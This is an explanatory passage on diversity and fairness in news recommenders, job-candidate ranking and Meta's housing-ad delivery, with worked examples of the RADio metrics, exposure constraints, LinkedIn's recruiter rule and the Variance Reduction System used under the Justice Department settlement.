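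These models conflict. A stirring article by an evicted tenant is a good recommendation under the critical model but a poor one under the deliberative model. A feed full of specialist housing news might count as a filter bubble, but a liberal could defend it as a way for experts to become more expert. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for diverse recommendations. Helberger thinks the deliberative recommender could suit public broadcasters, and ZDF's duties of impartiality and balance fit it fairly well.

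*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* objects that research on algorithmic news diversity draws mostly on liberal and deliberative theories, which look for rational ways to resolve disagreement, and neglects agonism, which treats conflict as a permanent part of politics. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) reports that staff interviewed at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, all with public missions, had widely varying ideas of what diversity meant.

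### Measuring the distance from a target

Computer scientists commonly measure diversity by how different the items in a list are from each other, on average. That measure has no place for a view about which differences matter. Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five alternatives in *Recommenders with a mission* (2020):

- *calibration*: how closely the list matches the reader's own interests and reading level
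- *fragmentation*: how far different readers see different events
- *activation*: how emotional the articles are
- *representation*: the mix of viewpoints
- *alternative voices*: the presence of people from minority or marginalised groups

Their later framework, RADio, calculates all five the same way, by comparing the mix of items in a recommended list with a reference mix. For representation, the reference is normally the mix in all articles available that day, though an organisation can choose another target.

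RADio first gives the item at rank $r$ a weight of $1/r$, because people are less likely to look at items further down the list. In a list of four, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. Adding up the shares for each topic gives the list's topic mix, $Q$.

The distance between $Q$ and the target $P$ is the square root of a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

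$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P) + H(Q)\big)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$ is the entropy of a mix, which is highest when all the topics have equal shares. The distance is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, because their average $M$ is then the same mix, and 1 when they have no topic in common.

Suppose an editor wants an even split between politics and sport.

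| Order of the four articles | Politics | Sport | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, politics, sport, sport | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Politics, sport, sport, politics | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Sport, politics, politics, politics | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

By a simple count, the first two lists are perfectly balanced. With position weights, the third list comes closest to the target, because a single sport story at the top counts for almost as much as the three politics stories below it. Whether these weights make sense depends on how people read. Vrijenhoek chose a steep discount because readers of news sites interact with only a small fraction of the articles, but someone who sees four headlines at once on a phone may divide their attention more evenly.

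The choice of target matters even more. Suppose the first list has two articles giving a majority view on rent control, followed by two giving a minority view, and 75% of the available articles take the majority side.

| Model of democracy | Target for majority and minority views | Distance of the same list |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory: reflect the available articles | 75% and 25% | 0.03 |
| Deliberative: equal space | 50% and 50% | 0.19 |
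| Critical: reverse the balance | 25% and 75% | 0.41 |

Vrijenhoek sets no viewpoint target for the liberal model. For the other models, the same list can be nearly ideal or badly skewed depending on the target, so a RADio score can't be interpreted until someone chooses a target. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) points out that the scores are not good or bad in themselves. *D-RDW* (2025), a method for steering news recommendations, even counted a large distance from the available articles as success, because political parties and emotional tone were unevenly distributed in its dataset.

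Once an organisation has named its target, though, an outsider with the lists and the labels could recalculate the score, which makes RADio more useful for an audit than a general promise of diversity. The labels are the weak point. In a trial on Microsoft News data, Vrijenhoek and colleagues used the strength of an article's sentiment as a proxy for activation, and counted a person as a minority voice if the software could not link them to a Wikipedia page. The second rule would class an obscure banker as marginalised and miss a famous campaigner from a persecuted minority. Vrijenhoek calls the software an imperfect approximation. An auditor would have to hand-check a sample of its labels before relying on any score.

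### The charge of paternalism

Someone who opens a broadcaster's app to find a crime drama may resent a public body deciding that they need a documentary on pensions. Helberger traces this complaint to a liberal tradition that has long accused the media of patronising their audiences. In this view, people who prefer cat videos are exercising their freedom. Helberger also acknowledges that nudging readers towards political news raises hard questions about when education becomes manipulation.

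The usual defence of ranking for diversity, as of reranking to reduce hostility, is that every ranking favours something. Tests of news recommenders support this, showing that models can favour certain kinds of content without anyone deciding that they should. When Vrijenhoek trained several standard recommenders on the same Microsoft News data, one prioritised sport and another almost always put food and recipes in the top three. At the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, models recommended very different kinds of content even when their data, targets and accuracy were alike.

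If several rankings predict clicks about equally well, a broadcaster can choose the most diverse one with very little loss to its audience. Making the ranking more diverse than that means showing people things they are less likely to choose, and the broadcaster needs some authority to do that. ZDF can point to its legal remit and to a supervisory board, which received ZDF's five goals in 2023.

German households have to pay for ZDF whether or not they watch it, whereas newspaper readers can cancel their subscriptions if they dislike the paper's choices. This strengthens the case for publishing targets as numbers, since people who cannot stop paying should at least be able to see what mix of programmes the ranking is meant to give them.

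## Fair exposure for job candidates

A recruitment site ranks people, and an employer who reads only the first few profiles will not interview anyone further down. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) use six applicants for a software job to measure how unequally a ranking can divide exposure, the attention a person can expect to receive at their position.

An applicant's relevance here is the share of employers who would find that person suitable. The three men have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Attention falls with position $j$ according to a formula common in search research:

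$$v_j = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

First place gets 1, second place 0.63 and sixth place 0.36. Sorting by relevance is best for employers, and it puts the men in the top three places. Their average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. (The paper says that the women get 30% less exposure, but its formula gives 45%.)

### Solving for a fair ranking

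No single order of these six people can give both groups the same exposure, because the group with first place always gets more, even if its other two members come last. Singh and Joachims therefore let the site choose at random among several orders and calculate how often it should use each.

They start with a table of probabilities, $P$, in which $P_{ij}$ is the chance that candidate $i$ takes position $j$. Every row must add up to 1, because each candidate has to be somewhere, and so must every column, because each position holds one person. A candidate's exposure is then $\sum_j P_{ij} v_j$. The site looks for the table that is most useful to employers:

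$$\max_P \; \sum_i \sum_j u_i \, P_{ij} \, v_j$$

Here $u_i$ is the candidate's relevance. The fairness constraint, such as equal average exposure for men and women, is one more equation. The objective and the constraints are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

The last step turns the table into rankings that an employer can see. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that any such table is a weighted mix of ordinary rankings, and a table for six candidates needs at most 26 of them. Equal exposure needs only two, which both alternate men and women in order of relevance, one starting with the best-rated man and the other with the best-rated woman. The site flips a coin to choose between them, preferably once per employer, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same list.

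This lowers the ranking's expected usefulness to employers by only 0.43%. As with the survey floor in the earlier two-post example, the constraint can be rewritten as a weight, here a bonus of 0.03 for each woman. With that bonus, every woman ties with a man, and the coin breaks the ties.

### Rival constraints

Equal exposure takes no account of merit. A second constraint makes each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance. Singh and Joachims also consider outcomes, which they model as clicks. The probability of a click is the chance that an employer looks at a candidate multiplied by the chance that the employer finds the candidate suitable. Their outcome rule makes clicks proportional to merit. Someone who cares about equal results might require the same number of clicks for both groups.

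| Rule | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0.710 | 0.391 | 0 |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.40% |
| Clicks in proportion to merit | 0.551 | 0.550 | 0.43% |
| Equal exposure | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.43% |
| Equal clicks | 0.541 | 0.561 | 0.47% |

So the rule determines whether women should get slightly less exposure than men, the same amount, or slightly more. Equal clicks require more exposure for women because employers are a little less likely to choose a woman they see than a man they see.

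The rules give similar results here only because the applicants have similar relevance. Suppose the men's relevances are 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women's are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, perhaps because the women work in another field. Equal exposure still leads to the same two alternating rankings, but now it makes them 21% less useful. Exposure in proportion to merit becomes impossible, because the men's merit is about 40 times the women's but the top three places get only 1.8 times as much attention as the bottom three. Even in the bottom three places, the women get more than their proportional share. Singh and Joachims think the right constraint depends on the application, and that job candidates have a stronger claim on a ranking than library books do.

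All of these rules compare groups, so they leave a lot of inequality within each group. Under the coin flip, the best-rated man gets an average exposure of 0.82 and the third man gets 0.37, although their relevance differs by only 0.02, which is the same problem the constraint was supposed to fix. Singh and Joachims note that each person could be treated as a group of one.

### Fairness over many searches

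Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, take that individual view. They accept that a single ranking will be unfair to somebody and add up attention and relevance over a series of rankings. The series is fair if this ratio is the same for every person $i$:

$$\frac{\sum_t a_i^t}{\sum_t r_i^t}$$

Here $a_i^t$ is the attention the person gets in ranking $t$ and $r_i^t$ is their relevance in it. For each new search, an integer program assigns people to positions, using a binary variable for each pair of person and position. Among the orders that keep at least a set fraction of the original ranking's quality, it picks the one that brings accumulated attention closest to accumulated relevance.

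Suppose two candidates, A and B, have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and employers look only at the top place. With no minimum quality, the method puts the candidates on top in the order A, B, A, B, A. After five searches, A has been first three times and B twice, exactly in proportion to their relevance. But by the researchers' quality measure, putting B first is only 62% as good as putting A first. If the site requires at least 80%, A is first every time and the unfairness grows with each search.

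Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. Airbnb ratings are nearly all high, so attention should be spread almost evenly. When only the top place got any attention, unfairness returned to nearly zero about once per cycle through the whole list, which for Boston meant 3,944 listings. A flat owner might be able to wait that long, but someone who needs a job this month can't. They may also appear in only a handful of searches, and the researchers found that when people appear in few rankings, the attention they receive takes longer to even out.

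They also assume that the site already knows each person's relevance. A real site learns it from clicks, and people at the top get more clicks because of their position. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, deal with both problems together. To estimate relevance, they divide each click by the probability that the user looked at that position, so a click on a position that one in four users looks at counts as four clicks.

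Their ranking method, FairCo, works like a thermostat. It adds a bonus to the score of anyone in a group that is behind:

$$s_i = u_i + \lambda \, \Delta_{g(i)}$$

Here $\Delta_{g(i)}$ is the total amount so far by which exposure per unit of merit for the candidate's group trails that of the best-served group. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, which is slow if $\lambda$ is very small and makes the rankings swing back and forth if $\lambda$ is too large. The researchers used $\lambda = 0.01$ throughout.

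In the six-applicant example, the first ranking gives the men 0.90 units of exposure per unit of merit and the women 0.51. The shortfall of 0.38 earns each woman a bonus of 0.0038, which is too small to change the order. After three such rankings the bonus is about 0.012, and the best-rated woman overtakes the third man. In the thirteenth ranking a woman comes first. After that, FairCo switches between the same two orders in which men and women alternate, with a woman on top about 43% of the time. This matches the linear program's answer for exposure in proportion to merit, but FairCo reaches it by sorting a list instead of solving an optimization problem.

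Morik and colleagues prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rankings, once the merit estimates have settled and provided that the available exposure does not exceed what some groups have earned. In simulations with left- and right-leaning news articles, FairCo greatly reduced unfairness with a small loss of ranking quality. It also did so when all the early readers came from one side, whereas sorting by click counts preserved that side's early advantage.

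All these methods depend on the attention formula. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) points to evidence that visually unusual items draw more attention than their position predicts. If one profile in a list stands out, perhaps because it is the only one with a photo, the site's record of each candidate's exposure will be wrong.

### LinkedIn's recruiter search

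*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the simpler rule that LinkedIn chose for LinkedIn Recruiter, which companies use to search its members for candidates. For each search, the system calculates each gender's share of the members who meet the recruiter's criteria. The top results should have the same mix, however far down the recruiter reads. If a gender makes up a share $p$ of the matching members, the first $k$ results must include at least $pk$ (rounded down) members of that gender.

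The system fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. Otherwise it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender below its maximum, which is $pk$ rounded up. This procedure always meets the minimums when there are two or three groups and enough candidates in each. With four or more groups, such as combinations of gender and age, it can miss them, and the engineers offer a slower procedure that always meets them.

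For the six applicants, this rule always produces the alternating list with a man on top. The list is perfectly representative, but the women's average exposure is 0.47 and the men's is 0.63. The women therefore get a quarter less exposure than the men, which is much better than 45% less but still unequal. The gap remains because the rounding always puts the higher-scoring group first, and first place gets a lot of exposure. The difference matters less when a search returns hundreds of results and the recruiter reads many of them.

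LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the new ranking.

| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew against the worst-represented gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share. At the old average, a gender had roughly 77% of its target share, and at the new average it had 99%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates answered positively did not change significantly. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

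This is unusually good evidence that a fairness constraint can be applied in practice with little loss, since it comes from a live product with paying customers. It is weaker evidence that candidates benefit, because total messages could have stayed level whether or not more of them went to women, and receiving a message is only an early step towards getting a job.

The engineers applied the rule after the model had scored everyone because this works with any model and catches distortions introduced by other business rules, such as removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company. This timing would also make the rule fairly easy to audit, since an outsider would need only the list of matching members, their recorded genders and the final order, not the model. However, only LinkedIn holds those records. It adopted the rule voluntarily, whereas a court-backed verifier checks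 Meta's limit on demographic skew in housing ads.

### Who decides what merit is

Relevance in hiring comes from employers' judgements, but most of these methods treat it as a fact about the candidate. Biega and colleagues use the system's prediction as a proxy for what a person deserves, and call it the best available ground truth. Singh and Joachims mention in a footnote that the gap of 0.03 in their example could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, but they set the problem aside.

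It is a serious problem for any rule based on merit. If those employers are the whole reason for the gap, then the men and women are equally good, and exposure in proportion to measured merit gives the women less than they deserve. Better data won't help. Morik and colleagues' estimates are "unbiased" in the sense that they correct for position, but the correction doesn't remove the effect of employers' prejudice on clicks. Equal exposure avoids the problem, and Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention for cases where a site suspects its scores are biased and can't fix them. But equal exposure can make the ranking much worse, as the example with very unequal relevances shows.

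LinkedIn's rule relies less on the scores because its target comes from the pool of people who match the search. But the recruiter defines that pool. If a recruiter asks for ten years of experience in a field that few women entered ten years ago, the pool will contain few women and the results will match its proportions.

In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) asked 40 people connected with Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency where Kaya works, what they would consider fair. They interviewed 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, 9 job seekers and 5 client organisations. Software at Jobindex suggests CVs to recruiters, who then encourage suitable people to apply.

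Almost everyone began with qualifications, saying that a qualified person should have the same chance as any other, regardless of age, gender or origin. But they disagreed about what counts as a qualification. One sales employee included personality and another included cultural fit, which could let employers treat a preference for people like themselves as a qualification. Clients had also told staff that they did not want recent graduates, people near retirement or women with small children.

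When the interviewers asked how to judge an actual list of 20 candidates, people went from talking about individuals to talking about groups. Many wanted to compare the list with the pool of qualified people, much as LinkedIn does. One job seeker said that a list of nurses with equal numbers of men and women would over-represent men. Only one of the 40 people fully supported equal quotas.

Some of their needs conflict with the idea that more exposure is always better. A recruiter said that fairness included not wasting candidates' time on jobs for which nobody would interview them, and job seekers made similar complaints. Ranking candidates higher for such jobs does not help them. Others wanted a decent explanation when they were rejected, which a ranking cannot provide. Two sales managers were more concerned that small companies should reach the same candidates as famous ones. But if the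 best candidates can answer only a limited number of messages, giving small firms more access to them leaves less for the large firms that also pay the agency.

Kaya and Bogers recommend comparing groups among qualified candidates, but warn that this can be unfair where past discrimination has shaped people's education and experience. Their sample was small, everyone in it was connected to one agency, and only two of the nine job seekers were women, so the study is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is.

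### Trouble with the measures

A site that has defined fairness still has to measure it, and researchers often introduced measures without checking how they behave. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, found that some fail because they divide by zero and that others have a perfect score that no ranking can reach. For example, if ten candidates compete for six places in total, at least four get none, so a measure that gives a perfect score only for an even spread will show unfairness whatever the site does. An auditor who didn't know this might fail a system that was as fair as possible.

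The choice of measure can also affect which system looks fairer. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the generalised entropy index, a measure of inequality from welfare economics. A higher score means more inequality, and a setting, $\alpha$, determines whether the people with the least or the most exposure affect the score more. Suppose two ranking methods divide exposure among four candidates as follows, where 1 is the average exposure.

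| | Exposure of the four candidates | Score at $\alpha = 0$ (stress on the least seen) | Score at $\alpha = 2$ (stress on the most seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate is almost invisible | 0.1, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| One candidate dominates | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 2.2 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Both scores are valid, but they reflect different views about whether it is worse to deny someone exposure or to let someone dominate it. Li and colleagues found several such reversals on three real datasets. A company that reports one number could therefore pick the setting that makes its ranking look fairer. The index also separates inequality between groups from inequality within them, which would show that the coin-flip ranking gives the two groups equal exposure but distributes it very unequally among the people in each.

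Measures that combine fairness and relevance in one score also have problems. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, instead compute the trade-off curve for a dataset and measure how far a system is from a chosen point on it. In their illustration, the system with the best average of the two scores is further from the balanced point than the other two systems. Across six datasets, existing combined measures did not reliably reflect this distance. Auditors therefore have good reason to ask for separate fairness and relevance scores, along with an estimate of what was achievable.

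### Does fair exposure keep people on a platform?

Morik and colleagues suggest that unfair exposure may drive people away, which would give companies a commercial reason to prevent it. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, tested whether fair exposure keeps people on matching platforms, where both sides must agree to a match. On a large Japanese dating platform, users with few matches were much more likely to leave within a month, and the first few matches made the most difference.

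Their own method, MRet, estimates for each user how the chance of staying rises with the number of matches. It then recommends the people for whom a match would most increase the total chance of staying, counting both the person who sees the list and the people on it. In a simulation with 2,000 users, MRet kept more users than FairCo and made about 70% as many matches as a method that maximised matches. FairCo spread matches without regard to how many each person needed, so some got more than enough while others left.

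FairCo did even worse in a simulation based on the dating platform's data, where most pairs of people would never match. It kept fewer users than maximising matches did. Exposure to people who will say no is of little use to either side when good matches are rare.

These results come from simulations. For the dating simulation, the researchers used a model to fill in missing matches and estimated the chance of staying from groups of similar users. Nobody has shown the same result in a live test or in hiring. Recruitment also differs from dating subscriptions in what counts as success for the company. A job seeker who finds a job has good reason to leave, so a site that ranked candidates to keep them around could favour the wrong people. It would still want to keep the employers who pay.

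Kishimoto and colleagues argue that users don't reward a platform just for equalising exposure, and that fairness is at best a rough proxy for retention. This is a sound objection to adopting fair exposure as a business strategy, but not to the claim that equally good candidates are owed a similar chance of being seen. That claim is a reason to impose a constraint even when doing so lowers performance on the objective.

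## Meta's limit on demographic skew in housing ads

From 2023, Meta had to meet a rule for housing ads much like LinkedIn's rule for candidate searches. Unlike LinkedIn, Meta was bound by a court settlement, which set numerical targets and deadlines and required an outside reviewer. The settlement followed research showing that Facebook could deliver an ad mostly to one sex or race even when the advertiser had tried to reach everyone.

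### How a neutral ad gets a skewed audience

Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out who would see them (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). They advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, targeting the same audience with the same bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

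Housing ads in North Carolina skewed by race but hardly at all by sex. White people made up about 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% of the audience for cheap houses for sale.

All the job ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, so the differences had to come from how Facebook handled their content. Facebook sells each ad slot by auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the value of a competing ad as

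$$V = b\,p + q$$

where $b$ is the advertiser's bid for an action such as a click, $p$ is the predicted probability that this person will take that action, and $q$ is a score for the ad's quality.

Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click on an ad for lumber jobs, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women would click. Ignoring ad quality, showing the ad is worth 2 cents for a man and 1.5 cents for a woman. If the best competing ad is always worth 1.8 cents, every man sees the job ad and no woman does, although women are three-quarters as likely to click. In practice, the value of competing ads varies, so the split is seldom total, but an auction can turn a modest difference in predicted clicks into a large difference in who sees the ad.

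Facebook made these predictions before anyone had reacted to the ad. Ali and colleagues took images that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Across the whole US audience, about 60% of the people shown the "male" squares were still men, compared with about 45% for the "female" ones, so software must have classified the images.

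The share of men in the audience for identical ads also depended on the budget, falling from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. Reaching women apparently costs more, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions to show them ads.

Ali and colleagues tested too few ads to show how Facebook delivers housing or job ads in general, but they showed that neutral targeting does not guarantee a neutral audience, which Facebook had disputed. When the US housing department sued it in 2019, the company replied that there was "no evidence" its delivery system had created discrimination. In a separate settlement that year, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. The settlement did not change the delivery algorithm, and may have increased its influence, because a broader target audience gives it more people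 to choose from.

### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, and the court approved a settlement six days later. The complaint in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* alleged that the algorithms choosing who saw housing ads relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, including race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed.

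The more important terms required Meta to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options that directly described or related to protected characteristics. Meta also had to build what became the Variance Reduction System, to make the demographic mix of the people who saw each housing ad closer to that of the people who could have seen it.

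### Comparing the two audiences

An ad's *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. People who saw more ads in that time count for more, since they offer more chances to show them this one. The system compares each group's share of those past impressions (showings of an ad), $e_g$, with its share of the new ad's impressions, $d_g$:

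$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

"Variance" here means the smallest share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. It is different from statistical variance.

Suppose Meta has shown an ad for a flat 2,000 times.

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of the ad's impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 49% | 6 |
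| Hispanic | 20% | 21% | 1 |
| African American | 15% | 22% | 7 |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 |

The differences add up to 16 points, so the variance for race is half that, 8%, and Meta would have to move 160 impressions to remove it. If women make up 60% of the eligible audience and 74% of the ad's audience, the variance for sex is ½ × (14 + 14) = 14%. Under a 10% limit, the ad would pass for race but fail for sex.

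In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's engineers explain why the baseline is the eligible audience. This audience does not depend on the ranking algorithm, so it is an independent standard for judging it. Using it also respects the advertiser's choices, which Meta's policies already restrict.

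### Estimating race

Users tell Meta their sex, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses US census data to calculate how likely a person with a given surname and postal area is to belong to each group. Meta assigns the person to a group when the probability reaches 50%.

To protect privacy, Meta handles impressions in batches and adds random noise to each batch's count for each group. This technique, differential privacy, makes it hard to infer anything about one person from the totals. The noise matters less as an ad runs, because random errors partly cancel. For example, if each batch held 100 impressions and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, that would be 10% of the impressions in the first batch. After 25 batches, the standard deviation of the total noise would be 50, or 2% of the ad's 2,500 impressions.

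### Changing bids while an ad runs

The system reduces the variance by multiplying the advertiser's part of the auction score by a number $m$:

$$V = m\,b\,p + q$$

In the lumber example, a multiplier of 1.3 for women would raise the ad's value from 1.5 to 1.95 cents, enough to beat the rival's 1.8. A multiplier of 0.8 for men would cut it from 2 to 1.6 cents, and the ad would lose.

However, the software that picks the multiplier does not receive anyone's sex or race. It gets a list of numbers summarising each person's activity, which Meta derives from a model trained to predict clicks. It also gets the direction of the skew in the latest count, for instance that too few women have seen the ad.

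Timmaraju and colleagues trained the software on batches. Suppose an ad has reached too few women. The system raises the ad's bid for ten people, and a later count shows seven impressions for women and three for men, so the batch's score is 7 − 3 = 4. The data don't identify which of the ten were women, so a neural network learns to give each person a value such that the ten values add up to the batch's score. Over many batches, people whose activity resembles that of the under-served group get high values, and the system raises bids for them.

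The system has separate controllers for sex and race, and it raises a bid only when both indicate that it should. Meta tested one version that could only raise bids and another that could also lower them. In a two-week live test, the version that only raised bids cut the number of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that also lowered bids cut it by 76% for sex and 54% for race. These reductions are relative, so if 40% of ads had exceeded the limit for race, about 18% would still have exceeded it with the version that also lowered bids.

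*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using sex and race directly. This seems right, because to steer an ad towards women, the software has to pick up signs of who is likely to be a woman, whether or not anyone labels those signs that way. The privacy protections limit what Meta records about individuals, but they do not stop the system from using signs of sex or race.

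### Targets and results

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the department and Meta agreed in January 2023 on how many ads had to stay within the limits, and the court would oversee the agreement until 27 June 2026. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed at the December level.

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the department's consent. Guidehouse published five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. The results below come from the fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers ads that ended between May and August 2024.

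| Ads and limit on variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
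| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat all eight targets by 3.4 to 8 percentage points. Even so, about one in six ads with at least 300 impressions missed the looser limit for race. The agreement allows some ads to miss the limit.

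Guidehouse recalculated every figure from Meta's own counts for each ad and got exactly Meta's results, but this match doesn't show that the counts were right. It tested the steps behind the counts with ten million invented users and 10,000 invented ads, and found that Meta drew its samples of eligible users fairly. It also looked for gaps in the real data, such as ads with too small a sample or many users of unknown race. When it assumed that every ad with a serious gap had failed, the share of ads that met the 10% limit for race, with smaller and larger ads combined, fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

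### What the system costs

None of the targets concerns cost, and Guidehouse received no information about it. Imana and colleagues measured it by buying ads like any other customer. Meta applies the system to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing, so the researchers ran pairs of identical ads and declared only one ad in each pair as housing. The ads were for other things, such as hair products, golf and university courses, because advertisers must declare real housing ads. Each ad ran for a day with a budget of $20.

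Across 36 pairs, the declared ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. Costs may rise because the system skips some of the people who are cheapest to reach. The ad for the hair product would normally skew towards Black women. Its audience became more even partly because both of the groups compared saw the ad less, which happened in four of six pairs.

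These ads were more likely than most to be skewed, so an ordinary housing ad may lose less. The two ads in each pair also went to different people, to keep them from competing with each other, and the comparison assumes that the housing label changes nothing else about delivery. Still, Meta's system makes advertisers pay for the constraint, so people looking for a home may see fewer ads. LinkedIn's test did not raise this concern, because it found no significant fall in messages.

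Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally between separate campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In most comparisons this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. They do not claim that it would meet the settlement's limits, because equal budgets may not buy equal numbers of impressions. Meta would also have to sort people by estimated race before delivery, which its present design is meant to avoid. Still, the test shows that evening out an audience does not have to cost as much as it does with Meta's system.

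### Is the eligible audience the right standard?

Matching the eligible audience is only one idea of fair exposure, and researchers have proposed others, including some for job candidates. Timmaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of this rule depends on how one interprets the targeting. If the targeting picks out people who qualify for a home, the rule gives qualified people an equal chance of seeing the ad. If the targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested, the rule just requires that groups see the ad at equal rates, whatever their members want or need.

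The baseline can also be skewed before the system starts. Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts, so the matched audience was about 43% Black. The system then delivered the ads to an audience that was 42% Black. A landlord whose contact list was mostly white would presumably get a mostly white audience, and the variance would still be very low.

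Other gaps come from the wording of the targets:

- The rule counts impressions, not people. Where the eligible audience is half male, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no variance at all.
- A small group can miss out entirely. In the example of the flat, nobody in the "Other" group need see the ad for it to pass the 10% limit, as long as no other group gets less than its share.
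- Every ad above the threshold counts equally, however many people see it. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% had 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race and leave most impressions uncorrected.

Imana and colleagues say the agreement permits the last of these, but they offer no evidence that Meta has done it. They suggest separate targets for small and large advertisers, which would be an easy fix.

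### Errors in estimated race

A Black user with a common surname who lives in a mostly white area may count as white. Such errors can hide skew. Suppose 20% of an ad's eligible audience is Black but 36% of its impressions go to Black users, so the true variance is 16%. If the method classes half of all Black users as white and makes no other mistakes, Meta will record Black shares of 10% and 18%. The measured variance will be 8%, and the ad will pass.

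Guidehouse checked how much the results depend on the 50% cut-off. On its invented data, a 60% cut-off without Meta's privacy noise lowered the share of ads within the 5% limit and raised the share within the 10% limit, by up to about 2 percentage points. Guidehouse judged Meta's choice reasonable and in line with common practice. This check shows whether Meta applied the method consistently, but measuring how often the method gets the race of real Facebook users wrong would require a sample of people who had stated their race.

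Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) defends the method as widely used and says that the added noise helps prevent anyone from identifying individuals. Imana and colleagues question the need for so much protection, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postal area can make the same estimate from public data. The noise also makes Meta's numbers harder to challenge, because Meta could blame any small discrepancy on it.

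### How much an outsider can verify

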